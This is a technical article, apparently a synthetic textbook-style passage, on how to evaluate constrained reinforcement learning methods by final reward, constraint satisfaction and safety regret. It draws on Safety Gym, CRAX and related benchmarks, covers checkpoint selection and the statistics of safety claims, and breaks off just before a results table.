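# Evaluating constrained reinforcement learning: final reward, constraint satisfaction and safety regret during training

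## Constrained reinforcement learning and the three things to measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network. At the start of training, its actions are close to random. Training means running the policy, seeing which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjusting the network to make those actions more likely.

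Constrained reinforcement learning uses a cost, which marks unsafe behaviour, as well as a reward. It seeks the policy that earns the most reward while keeping cost under a limit. Comparing methods is difficult because a method can produce a safe final policy after a great deal of unsafe behaviour during training. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed judging methods on three things: the reward of the final policy, whether that policy keeps to the limit, and how much unsafe behaviour occurred over the whole of training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven popular methods on a new benchmark and found that none dominates across its tasks.

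### The example task and the formal problem

Safety Gym, the set of simulated environments that Ray and colleagues released with their proposal, includes a task in which a small robot drives across a flat floor to a goal, marked by a green circle. When the robot arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. The robot earns reward for reaching goals and a little for getting closer to them. The floor also has hazards, which are circles that the robot can drive through. Each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random between episodes, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode, equivalent to spending 2.5% of the steps in hazards.

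The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. Write $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$. For a policy $\pi$, the episodic return and the episodic cost are

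$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. With $d$ for the cost limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The policies that meet the condition form the feasible set, $\Pi_C$, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. If there are several costs, a feasible policy must meet the limit on each one. Safety Gym's evaluation combines all sources of danger into a single cost, so there is only one limit.

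The limit applies to an average. A robot that stays out of hazards for nine episodes and spends 250 steps in them in the tenth has an average episodic cost of 25, and is feasible. Designers who find this unacceptable can instead bound the probability of an episode with very high cost, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or the cost in each state. A person has to choose the value of $d$, because the mathematics does not determine it.

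For a small CMDP whose transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the optimal policy exactly. A robot with continuous sensors and motors in an unfamiliar room has to learn its policy instead.

### Why cost stays apart from reward

The obvious alternative is to drop the constraint and fine the agent. Choose a weight $w$, subtract $w$ times the cost from the reward, and run any ordinary algorithm on the result. To see what goes wrong, suppose that the robot could learn one of three policies, with these invented scores:

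| Policy | $J_r$ | $J_c$ | Total at $w=0.1$ | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight through hazards | 25 | 60 | **19** | −5 | −35 |
| Steers around most hazards | 18 | 22 | 15.8 | **7** | −4 |
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With a limit of 25, the middle policy is the right answer. Under the fine, it scores highest only if $w$ lies between about 0.18 and 0.82. Below that range the robot does best by going through the hazards, and above it by never moving. The designer cannot work out the range in advance, because it depends on the scores of policies that nobody has trained yet. It also depends on the units of reward. Doubling all the rewards doubles both ends of the range but does not change the meaning of "at most 25 steps in a hazard". Ray and colleagues' main objection to fixed penalties is that a designer cannot convert a desired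 level of safety into the correct weight and check it before training.

Experiments support this. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle and penalised it for leaving a safe strip. The robot accumulated very large penalties when the penalty weight was 1, and never learnt to earn any reward when it was 5. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) found a similar problem with a two-jointed arm reaching for a target near an obstacle. At the lowest of four collision penalties the arm never learnt to avoid the obstacle, and at the highest it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) fixed the size of the penalty and varied how close to a wall it began to apply. The best distance differed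 from task to task, with no visible pattern.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine and finds out afterwards how many collisions result. Constrained reinforcement learning instead has the designer set an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

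Someone still has to write the cost function, and if it leaves out a danger, a policy can satisfy $J_c \le d$ and still be unsafe. Critics have therefore argued that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human judgements, just as they can learn rewards. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since "do not hit people" applies whatever the robot is building, but their experiments do not test this.

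### The algorithms

Five algorithms recur in the results. Two of them, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), ignore cost and serve as a reference for how an agent behaves without constraints. TRPO improves the policy in small steps, keeping the new policy's action probabilities close to the old one's, because a single large step can ruin a neural network policy. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each step, but with simpler computations.

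PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable fine to each of these. They look for a balance point of

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

which in practice means that the weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The weight takes time to catch up with the policy, so the theory promises a feasible policy only once training has converged, with no promise about the policies along the way.

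Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, is a version of TRPO that computes a new weight from scratch at every update. It looks for the best small step whose predicted cost stays within the limit. In theory, the amount by which each new policy can exceed $d$ is bounded, and the bound shrinks with the step size. But the predictions contain errors, and when the policy exceeds the limit, CPO may have to take a step that only reduces cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which proposes a rival method, notes that such recoveries are often difficult and do not always work.

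### Safe exploration

CPO's guarantee about every update matters because an agent can do harm while it is still learning. Exploration means trying actions that do not look best on present knowledge, to find out more. In a video game, the worst outcome is a lost life. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets, which may flail about at random at first, when there may be people within reach. The problem of learning without doing unacceptable harm in the process is called safe exploration.

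Engineers can often write safeguards by hand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot helicopter with a built-in routine that takes over from the learnt policy and climbs whenever the helicopter is too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A system that runs a power grid probably has too many possible failures to list.

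Without such knowledge, an agent learning by trial and error has to make mistakes. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for model-free agents, which learn directly from experience and do not build a model of their environment to plan with. Such an agent cannot learn to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized. A large penalty does not help, since the agent has to incur it to learn that it exists.

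Ray and colleagues trained the simplest Safety Gym robot for ten million steps, or ten thousand episodes. A run that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 hazard steps per episode throughout would include 250,000 steps inside hazards, and a run that exceeded the limit early on could include many more. These steps hurt no one in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues count them because they expect training to move into the real world, above all for tasks that involve people, whom simulators imitate badly. The importance of safety regret for a given system depends a good deal on whether that forecast holds for it.

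### How papers compared methods before 2019

Researchers who agreed that behaviour during training mattered reported it in different ways. Some plotted average cost against training time and inspected the curve, as Achiam and colleagues did for CPO and a Lagrangian method. They observed that CPO held cost close to the limit, and they pointed to a "spike" in the Lagrangian curve on the four-legged robot. In most of their tasks, the curve showed the plain cost plus the estimated chance of entering an unsafe state soon, because CPO constrained that sum.

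In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) had an agent cross a grid of 625 squares with obstacles, under limits of 1 and 5 obstacle visits. They concluded from the curves that the Lagrangian method was more likely than their own to exceed the limit during training. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) compared methods on simulated robots and wrote that the Lagrangian cost "tends to jiggle around" the threshold.

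These descriptions may well be accurate, but they are hard to compare across papers, and it is hard to judge totals by eye. Suppose two runs of 1,000 episodes each have a cost limit of 25 per episode. In the first, cost is 25 except for ten episodes at 200, and in the second it is 30 throughout. The second run has the higher total cost, 30,000 compared with 26,750, even though its curve looks nearly perfect and the first has an alarming spike.

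Saunders and colleagues defined certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*, and plotted the running total. Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them caused far fewer, but their total kept rising. In *Pong*, this happened because the network gradually forgot that the forbidden zone was penalized, and the agent had to enter it again to relearn this.

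Pham and colleagues counted collisions over 15,000 training episodes. Two of their penalty settings gave similar reward, but one led to half as many collisions as the other, which the reward curves alone would not have shown.

Dalal and colleagues also counted violations. Their method corrects each action before the agent carries it out, and they reported no violations in any of ten repetitions on four tasks. However, they counted only the violations in separate evaluation episodes, one run after each training episode. An agent usually acts with extra randomness while it trains, so this count can miss harm that exploration causes.

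### The three-part protocol

Ray and colleagues came down on the side of counting, with the condition that the count should cover everything the agent actually did in training and not a separate set of test runs. Their protocol has three parts:

1. **Final reward:** the episodic return $J_r$ of the final policy.
2. **Constraint satisfaction:** whether the episodic cost $J_c$ of the final policy is at most $d$.
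3. **Safety regret:** the unsafe behaviour accumulated over the whole training run, which they measure by the cost rate $\rho_c$, the total cost divided by the total number of environment steps.

In this evaluation of the five algorithms, the Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limit more reliably than CPO did, the opposite of what Achiam's own 2017 paper had found. The new measures cannot fully explain the reversal, because the tasks had also changed and were probably harder, and this version of CPO left out the enlarged cost that had given the original a margin of safety.

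## The reward of the final policy

The first measure in Ray and colleagues' protocol is the episodic return $J_r$ of the final policy. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a simulated robot, so researchers run the policy for $N$ test episodes and take the average:

$$\hat{J}_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t^{(i)},$$

where $r_t^{(i)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of test episode $i$. The sum is undiscounted, so a goal reached at step 900 counts as much as one reached at step 10. Training usually works differently. Tomilin and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99, which shrinks a reward by 1% for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. They then report undiscounted sums. Their agents therefore learn to maximise something slightly different from the number in the results table.

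### Which policy counts as final

A training run produces a new policy at every update, and later policies are not always better. Lagrangian methods are especially prone to swings, because the penalty weight lags behind the cost it responds to. Suppose that the last five checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) of such a run have these invented test scores, with a cost limit of 25:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
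|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $J_r$ | 16 | 22 | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| $J_c$ | 20 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 15 |

A researcher could report any of four final rewards for this run:

| Rule | $J_r$ | $J_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy | 14 | 15 |
| Average of the last five | 19 | 26.6 |
| Highest return | 25 | 41 |
| Highest return within the limit | 18 | 24 |

The last policy looks safe but has a poor return. Stopping training two checkpoints earlier would have produced an unsafe policy with an excellent return. The average depends less on when training stops, but no policy in the run has a return of 19 and a cost of 26.6. Choosing the policy with the highest return is the worst rule here, because return and cost rise together when the penalty is weak, and the rule therefore selects the least safe policy.

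In practice, the choice often depends on the software. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes three rules in common libraries. Some libraries return the last policy by default, some return the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, and some can pause at intervals to run separate validation episodes and keep the policy that does best on those. Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven standard control tasks, with 30 repetitions of each, and estimated the true return of every policy during training from 500 fixed starting states. They found that the usual rules can return a policy considerably worse than the best one in the run, and they recommend validation with a limit on its computing time.

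They measure a rule's accuracy by the return of the policy it chooses, scaled so that the worst policy visited scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the five checkpoints above were the whole run, choosing the last policy would score 0, and choosing the best feasible policy would score only 4/11, or 0.36. The measure is sensible for the unconstrained tasks they studied. In constrained learning, the "best" policy has to mean the best feasible one, or the measure rewards choosing checkpoint 3.

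Picking a checkpoint by its test score also biases the reported reward upward. Suppose every checkpoint has a true return of 18 and test scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of five scores will then be about 20.3 on average, and the highest of twenty about 21.7. Testing more often therefore raises the reported reward without improving any policy. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of episodes and scoring it with another removes this bias. Echevarrieta and colleagues did this by using different starting states for the two.

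*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares scores under several checkpoint rules, which gives an idea of how much the choice of rule matters in a different field, the training of language models by reinforcement learning. Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark, instead of stopping every method at the same training budget, raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the paper's own methods. The main results held, but in several comparisons decided by less than a point, a different method came out ahead.

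Checkpoint selection can also be part of the algorithm. *For SALE* (2023) describes a method that replaces its saved policy only when the current one has a better worst result over a few assessment episodes, which favours steady policies over erratic ones. These are training episodes, separate from the test episodes. This is legitimate because anyone deploying the method would get the same policy. A checkpoint that the researcher picks afterwards by looking at the test scores is much harder to defend. The reward and the cost have to come from the same checkpoint, whatever the selection rule.

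### Sampled actions, fixed actions and training episodes

PPO, TRPO and their constrained versions learn stochastic policies. For each observation, the network produces a probability distribution over actions, and the agent samples an action from it. At test time, the researcher can keep sampling actions or make the policy deterministic by always taking the most probable action. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice to train a stochastic policy and deploy only its deterministic version, partly because random actions are undesirable for safety.

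Removing the randomness from a policy's actions can raise or lower its reward. A robot passing between two hazards does better without random movements, but a robot stuck in a corner may need one to get out. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of agents trained on procedurally generated video games, reports results both with and without random sampling. It warns that test software can be labelled deterministic while still sampling at every step, so the only reliable check is to read the code. It also warns that the running average over recent training episodes, which training software commonly logs, doesn't describe any single policy because several successive policies contribute to it.

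Papers are not always clear about which number they use. In the main text, Tomilin and colleagues describe their final rewards as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, but in an appendix they describe them as sums from the training episodes.

The difference between training and test results can be large. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight constrained algorithms on industrial planning problems such as managing stock and scheduling power stations. It compared the average from the last training epoch (the final batch of training episodes) with the average over 10 test episodes. A gap counted as significant if it was more than 100 and also more than 30% in relative terms, but the relative condition was dropped when the training figure was below 0.1 in absolute value. On a task about expanding a power grid, four of the eight algorithms had a significant gap in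 reward. Gaps in cost were also common.

Most of these tasks are deterministic, so unlucky test episodes are probably not the explanation. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between stored experience and the current policy hurts algorithms that learn from that experience, and that penalties in other algorithms adapt too slowly. The switch from sampled to fixed actions may also contribute.

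The check is worth copying, but the threshold of 100 does not suit every task. On two production scheduling tasks, test rewards ranged from about −10 to −48. A policy whose reward fell from −12 in training to −48 in testing would pass, because the difference is only 36.

### High reward from breaking the constraint

Even when everyone measures final reward the same way, it means little without the cost. In CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task, a simulated human figure earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit. At the easiest level, PPO, which ignores cost, earned a reward of 5,376, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443. But PPO's episodic cost was 1,153, well over the cost limit of 25, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 12.

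Constrained algorithms can also earn more reward by violating constraints when their constraint handling fails. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared their method with TRPO-Lagrangian and others on speed-limited robots, with the cost limit set to zero. On a one-legged hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had the most violations and also earned more reward. Narava and colleagues attribute the extra reward directly to the violations.

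In an example from Ramanujam and colleagues, an agent runs an industrial plant with three compressors for a month. Its reward is minus the money it spends on production and on buying product from outside, and failing to meet customers' demand counts as a cost. The agent can therefore increase its reward by leaving demand unmet, because it then spends less. A Lagrangian version of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) had a reward of −274, far better than TRPO-Lagrangian's −1,273, but its cost was 11,461, compared with 20 for TRPO-Lagrangian. It also had among the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failure.

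### Low reward from failure or from caution

A low final reward is also ambiguous, because the agent may never have learnt the task, or may have learnt it but stayed much further from danger than the designer asked. The policy's cost helps to distinguish these cases. If a feasible policy has a cost of $J_c$, then $d - J_c$ is its unused cost budget, the amount it could still have incurred without exceeding the limit $d$.

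Tomilin and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. With a cost limit of 25, its final cost was 5.4 on a task of driving a robot to goals and 0.4 on a task of making a four-legged robot run under a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian incurred most of the allowed cost on both tasks and earned more reward. If safety beyond the limit has no further value, as in Ray and colleagues' view of constraints, SAC-Lagrangian gave up reward without any benefit. A designer who chose 25 as the highest tolerable cost, but would prefer less, may think the added safety was worth the lost reward.

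An agent can leave much of its budget unused without being cautious. On Humanoid Velocity, First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) ended with a cost of 3.1, but its reward was 228, less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's. Tomilin and colleagues report that it barely learnt the task, and a humanoid that hardly moves stays under the speed limit. On some other tasks, the cost limit makes no difference. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, in which a two-legged robot walks past hazard zones, PPO had a cost of 15 without being trained to avoid them.

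Training the same robot without a constraint helps separate the explanations. Ray and colleagues did this with Doggo, a four-legged robot. With unconstrained algorithms, it learned to walk and earned high returns, while PPO-Lagrangian's average return on the six Doggo tasks was 0.0 as a fraction of PPO's. The robot and the learning algorithm could evidently do the task, so the low return came from having to learn to walk and avoid cost at the same time.

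Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint for half of the steps on the hardest level of Walker Pathway, then used the resulting policy as the starting point for constrained algorithms. The final policies used more of the budget and earned more reward than policies trained with the constraint from the start, which had been too conservative. This method did not help on the other tasks they tried, and it requires a long period of training in which nothing discourages unsafe behaviour.

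How much reward an agent loses by leaving budget unused also depends on where the limit is. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

### How quickly the agent learnt

Two methods can end with the same reward when one of them got there in a tenth of the time. Tomilin and colleagues measure this with reward efficiency, the normalised area under the curve of return against training time:

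$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{1}{J_r^{\text{best}}}\cdot\frac{1}{b-a}\int_{a}^{b} J_r(t)\,dt.$$

Here $J_r(t)$ is the episodic return after $t$ environment steps, training runs from step $a$ to step $b$, and $J_r^{\text{best}}$ is the highest final return among the compared methods on the task, excluding unconstrained PPO. A method's final return is the average over the last 10% of its curve. Suppose two methods start at 0 and finish at 20, the best final return on the task. One climbs steadily for the first fifth of training and then stays level, which gives it an efficiency of 0.9. The other climbs steadily until the end and has an efficiency of 0.5.

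They calculated this for four methods on the easiest level of CRAX's eight tasks. Besides PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, these were PPO-PID, which adjusts the penalty weight with a controller designed to damp its swings, and P3O, which raises its penalty step by step while the agent is over the limit. The ordering differed from the one by final reward:

- P3O ended with more reward than both PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on four tasks, but learnt faster than both on five. It had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID.
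- On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian finished just ahead of PPO-PID, with 2,443 against 2,416, but PPO-PID was the more efficient.
- FOCOPS was the most efficient method on three tasks and barely learnt on three others, so an average over tasks describes it badly.

Like final reward, reward efficiency does not include cost. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also exceeded the cost limit by the most during training on every task where any of the four methods exceeded it, except Point Circle. The scale can also depend on unsafe policies. On Point Circle, where a robot earns reward for circling a fixed point at a set distance and incurs cost for leaving a permitted area, P3O had the highest final reward of the four methods, with a cost of 29. The scores are also relative, so adding a better method to the comparison lowers the other methods' scores.

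### Comparing returns across tasks

Raw returns do not average well over tasks. In CRAX, a good return is about 9,000 on Walker Pathway and about 16 on Spider Lift, so a plain average would ignore Spider Lift almost entirely. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each return by the return of unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}.$$

Each score is a return divided by PPO's return, so PPO scores 1. PPO's return is averaged over its last five epochs to reduce noise. Over all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, TRPO had an average score of 1.094, CPO 0.784, TRPO-Lagrangian 0.331 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.24.

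PPO earned its return by ignoring the hazards, so a feasible policy may be unable to match it. The best feasible return could be 0.3 or 0.9 on this scale, so a score of 0.24 does not show how much of the achievable return the policy obtained.

PPO's return is not an upper bound on the return of constrained algorithms. On the middle level of CRAX's Point Goal task, FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6, while PPO earned 30.0 with a cost of 97.3, which would give FOCOPS a normalised return of 2.4. PPO must have missed much better policies, because removing a constraint leaves every feasible policy available and so can never lower the best achievable return. In Safety Gym, TRPO's normalised return averaged 1.436 on the simplest robot and 0.688 on Doggo. Using TRPO as the reference would therefore have lowered the other algorithms' scores on the simplest robot and raised them on Doggo, without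 any change in their behaviour.

A normalized return also depends on which return counts as zero. In CRAX's Humanoid Height task, the agent gets 1 point per step on top of its forward speed, so an agent that balanced in place for 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points. Dividing that by PPO's return would make standing still look like real progress. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* uses the return of a random agent, measured under the same test conditions, as a floor. If the random agent earns 10, the reference agent 20 and the trained agent 12, simple division gives the trained agent 0.6, but its improvement over random is only a fifth of the reference agent's.

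The best reference would be the highest return that a safe policy can achieve. Ramanujam and colleagues could calculate this for some of their planning problems, using optimisation software that enforces every constraint. On the stock management task, the optimum was 11,266. The best learnt policy earned 7,599 (67% of the optimum) and incurred no constraint cost. A simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls below a threshold earned 10,949 (97%). Comparing only the learning algorithms would have identified a clear winner, but not shown that a textbook rule earns more.

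## Whether the final policy satisfies the constraint

The second measure in Ray and colleagues' protocol is whether the episodic cost $J_c$ of the final policy is at most the limit $d$. Papers often call a policy that meets the limit "safe". Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25 per episode. Someone who hears that a robot is safe will probably expect more than a low average cost, and a designer can impose stronger conditions.

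### Four meanings of "safe"

Let $C$ be the total cost of one episode. It varies from episode to episode, and $J_c$ is its average. A claim of safety could refer to any of these conditions:

- Expected cost: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, the standard condition in a CMDP.
- Chance constraint: $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$, so at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes can exceed the limit.
- Tail constraint: the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes is at most some limit. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.
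- Per-step constraint: $c_t = 0$ at every step of every episode.

Here are three invented policies, with $d = 25$:

| Policy | Cost per episode | Average | Episodes over 25 | Average of worst 5% | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| Rarely disastrous | 0 in 96%, 500 in 4% | 20 | 4% | 400 | 96% |
| Often slightly over | 10 in 90%, 30 in 10% | 12 | 10% | 30 | 0% |

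All three are feasible in the usual sense. The steady policy and the rarely disastrous one have the same average cost, yet the steady policy never exceeds the limit, while the other exceeds it twentyfold in one episode out of 25. (The worst 5% of the disastrous policy's episodes are the 4% that cost 500 and another 1% that cost nothing, which gives 400.)

The stronger conditions also differ in which policies satisfy them. The rarely disastrous policy satisfies a chance constraint with $\delta = 5\%$, while the policy that is often slightly over the limit violates it, even though that policy never costs more than 30. The results are reversed under a tail constraint that caps the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at 50. No policy in the table meets the per-step constraint. The steady policy incurs a cost of 20 in every episode, which would mean hitting twenty people per episode if each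 unit of cost were a collision with a person. The rarely disastrous policy comes closest to meeting the constraint, with no cost in 96% of its episodes.

An expected-cost limit does give some protection against disasters. By Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that cannot be negative,

$$\Pr(C \ge x) \le \frac{J_c}{x}.$$

A policy with $J_c \le 25$ can therefore have a cost of 250 or more in at most 10% of its episodes, and 500 or more in at most 5%. This is weak protection. The rarely disastrous policy, with an average cost of 20, reaches 500 in 4% of episodes, which is the most its average allows ($20/500 = 4\%$). A tail constraint is much stronger. If the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes is at most 25, then at most 5% of episodes can exceed 25, and the overall average cannot exceed 25.

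Some guarantees mention a probability but are not chance constraints. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm that samples many possible models of how the robot moves. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost is below a slightly tightened limit in every model. With enough samples, at least one model is probably close to the truth. Under their assumptions, which include a starting policy that is safe in every initially plausible model, each policy the agent runs then has $J_c \le d$ with high probability. That probability is the chance that the bound on expected cost holds. It does not limit how often a single episode's cost exceeds $d$, so the rarely disastrous policy could still qualify. Vignola and colleagues leave per-step safety to future work.

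### The case for a limit of zero

A cost limit of 25 is reasonable when cost measures something like battery use or motor wear. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue against such a limit when each unit of cost is a catastrophe, because no number of catastrophes is acceptable. They set $d = 0$. Since costs cannot be negative, the average can be zero only if essentially every episode has zero cost, so the expected-cost and per-step conditions coincide at this limit.

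They also object that a positive limit tends to become a tuning parameter. To make progress, an algorithm needs an amount of violation of about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a box-pushing task, and well below 1 on tasks with a speed limit. A researcher who picks the limit that makes learning work is no longer stating a safety requirement. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit of existing algorithms from 0 to 15, the policies on the easier tasks became much less safe for little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but the policies became clearly less safe.

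To judge policies against a limit of zero, they report the safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no cost, and the safe reward, which is the average return when every unsafe episode counts as zero. They ran their tests in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, and calculated both measures over the last 50 training episodes. On the harder version of the goal-driving task, their own algorithm had an average cost of 18. That policy would pass the usual limit of 25, although 32% of its episodes included a violation.

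Average cost can also rank two algorithms wrongly for someone who cares about the number of unsafe episodes. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, Wagner and colleagues' algorithm had an average cost of 0.87, compared with 0.14 for CUP, an existing algorithm. But 98% of its episodes had no violation, compared with 90% of CUP's. Its few unsafe episodes must have had a far higher average cost than CUP's.

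Nearly every algorithm fails a limit of zero. On the goal task, the highest safety probability among the eleven algorithms was 88%, and the algorithm that reached it had a negative reward. A yes-or-no verdict would mark all eleven as failures without showing which was closest, so the comparison has to use the share of safe episodes. Zero is also the wrong target for some tasks. Tomilin and colleagues contrast nuclear reactor control, where there is no margin for error, with driving among unpredictable pedestrians, where perfect safety may be unattainable. If cost counted every time a pedestrian came within two metres, a car might be able to meet a limit of zero only by staying parked.

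Much of this disagreement is probably about what the cost function represents. Spending 25 steps inside a Safety Gym hazard is much easier to accept if the hazard stands for rough ground than if it stands for a person.

### How many test episodes a claim needs

Nobody can observe the probability of a violation directly. A tester can only run $n$ episodes and count the violations. Suppose there are none. If the true probability of a violation is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

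$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. The approximation is slightly too high for small $n$, so this table gives the exact values:

| Clean test episodes | 95% upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

After ten clean episodes, meaning episodes without a violation, a tester cannot rule out a policy that fails one time in four. After a thousand, the tester can rule out failure rates above about one in 330. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million would take about three million clean episodes. A few violations raise the upper bound on the failure rate but leave it useful. With one violation in $n$ episodes the bound is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$.

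The calculation assumes that test episodes resemble those in actual use and that the tester did not choose the policy because of its clean record. Suppose a training run has 20 checkpoints, each of which fails in 10% of episodes. Each checkpoint has a 35% chance of completing ten test episodes without a failure, so at least one almost certainly will. As with reward, the tester therefore needs to evaluate the chosen checkpoint on new episodes.

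Estimating average cost is no easier when most of the cost comes from rare episodes. With ten test episodes, the rarely disastrous policy has a 66% chance of showing no disaster, which makes its estimated cost 0. A single disaster raises the estimate to 50, so ten episodes can never give the true average of 20. Even with 128 episodes, the number Tomilin and colleagues report using, the policy has about a one in four chance of showing seven or more disasters, which would push the estimate above 25 and make a feasible policy look infeasible.

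Policies with well-behaved costs can also be hard to classify, because a good constrained algorithm tends to use most of its budget and end up close to the limit. On the easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 with an average cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 with an average cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues count FOCOPS as unsafe there and PPO-Lagrangian as the best safe method. On the hardest level of Reacher Reach, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, CRPO earned the highest reward of any constrained method, but it also counted as unsafe, with a cost of 25.0 when rounded to one decimal place.

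Differences this small are well within sampling noise. If the cost of a policy's episodes has a standard deviation of 25, an average over 128 episodes has a standard error of 2.2. It would take about 1,700 episodes to show with 95% confidence that a policy with a measured cost of 24 is under the limit. A fairer report would use three verdicts: feasible if the whole confidence interval is below the limit, infeasible if it is all above, and undecided otherwise. By that standard, both FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian would probably be undecided on Point Goal.

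The yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how large a violation is. P3O exceeded the limit in seven of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, but never by more than 4. Unconstrained PPO exceeded it in 21, once with a cost of 1,245. The excess cost, $\max(0, J_c - d)$, distinguishes slight violations from large ones.

### A stricter protocol

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use a much more demanding test, which requires the system to stay inside a safe set at every step, from every starting state of interest. They train each method with ten seeds and test each resulting policy on 1,000 episodes. They report the share of safe episodes among all 10,000, the share for a typical seed, and the largest violation in any episode.

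Both of their tasks tempt the agent to break the constraint. In one, a simple vehicle earns reward for following a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but it has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. In the other, a drone follows a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres under a ceiling of 3 metres. These are some of the results:

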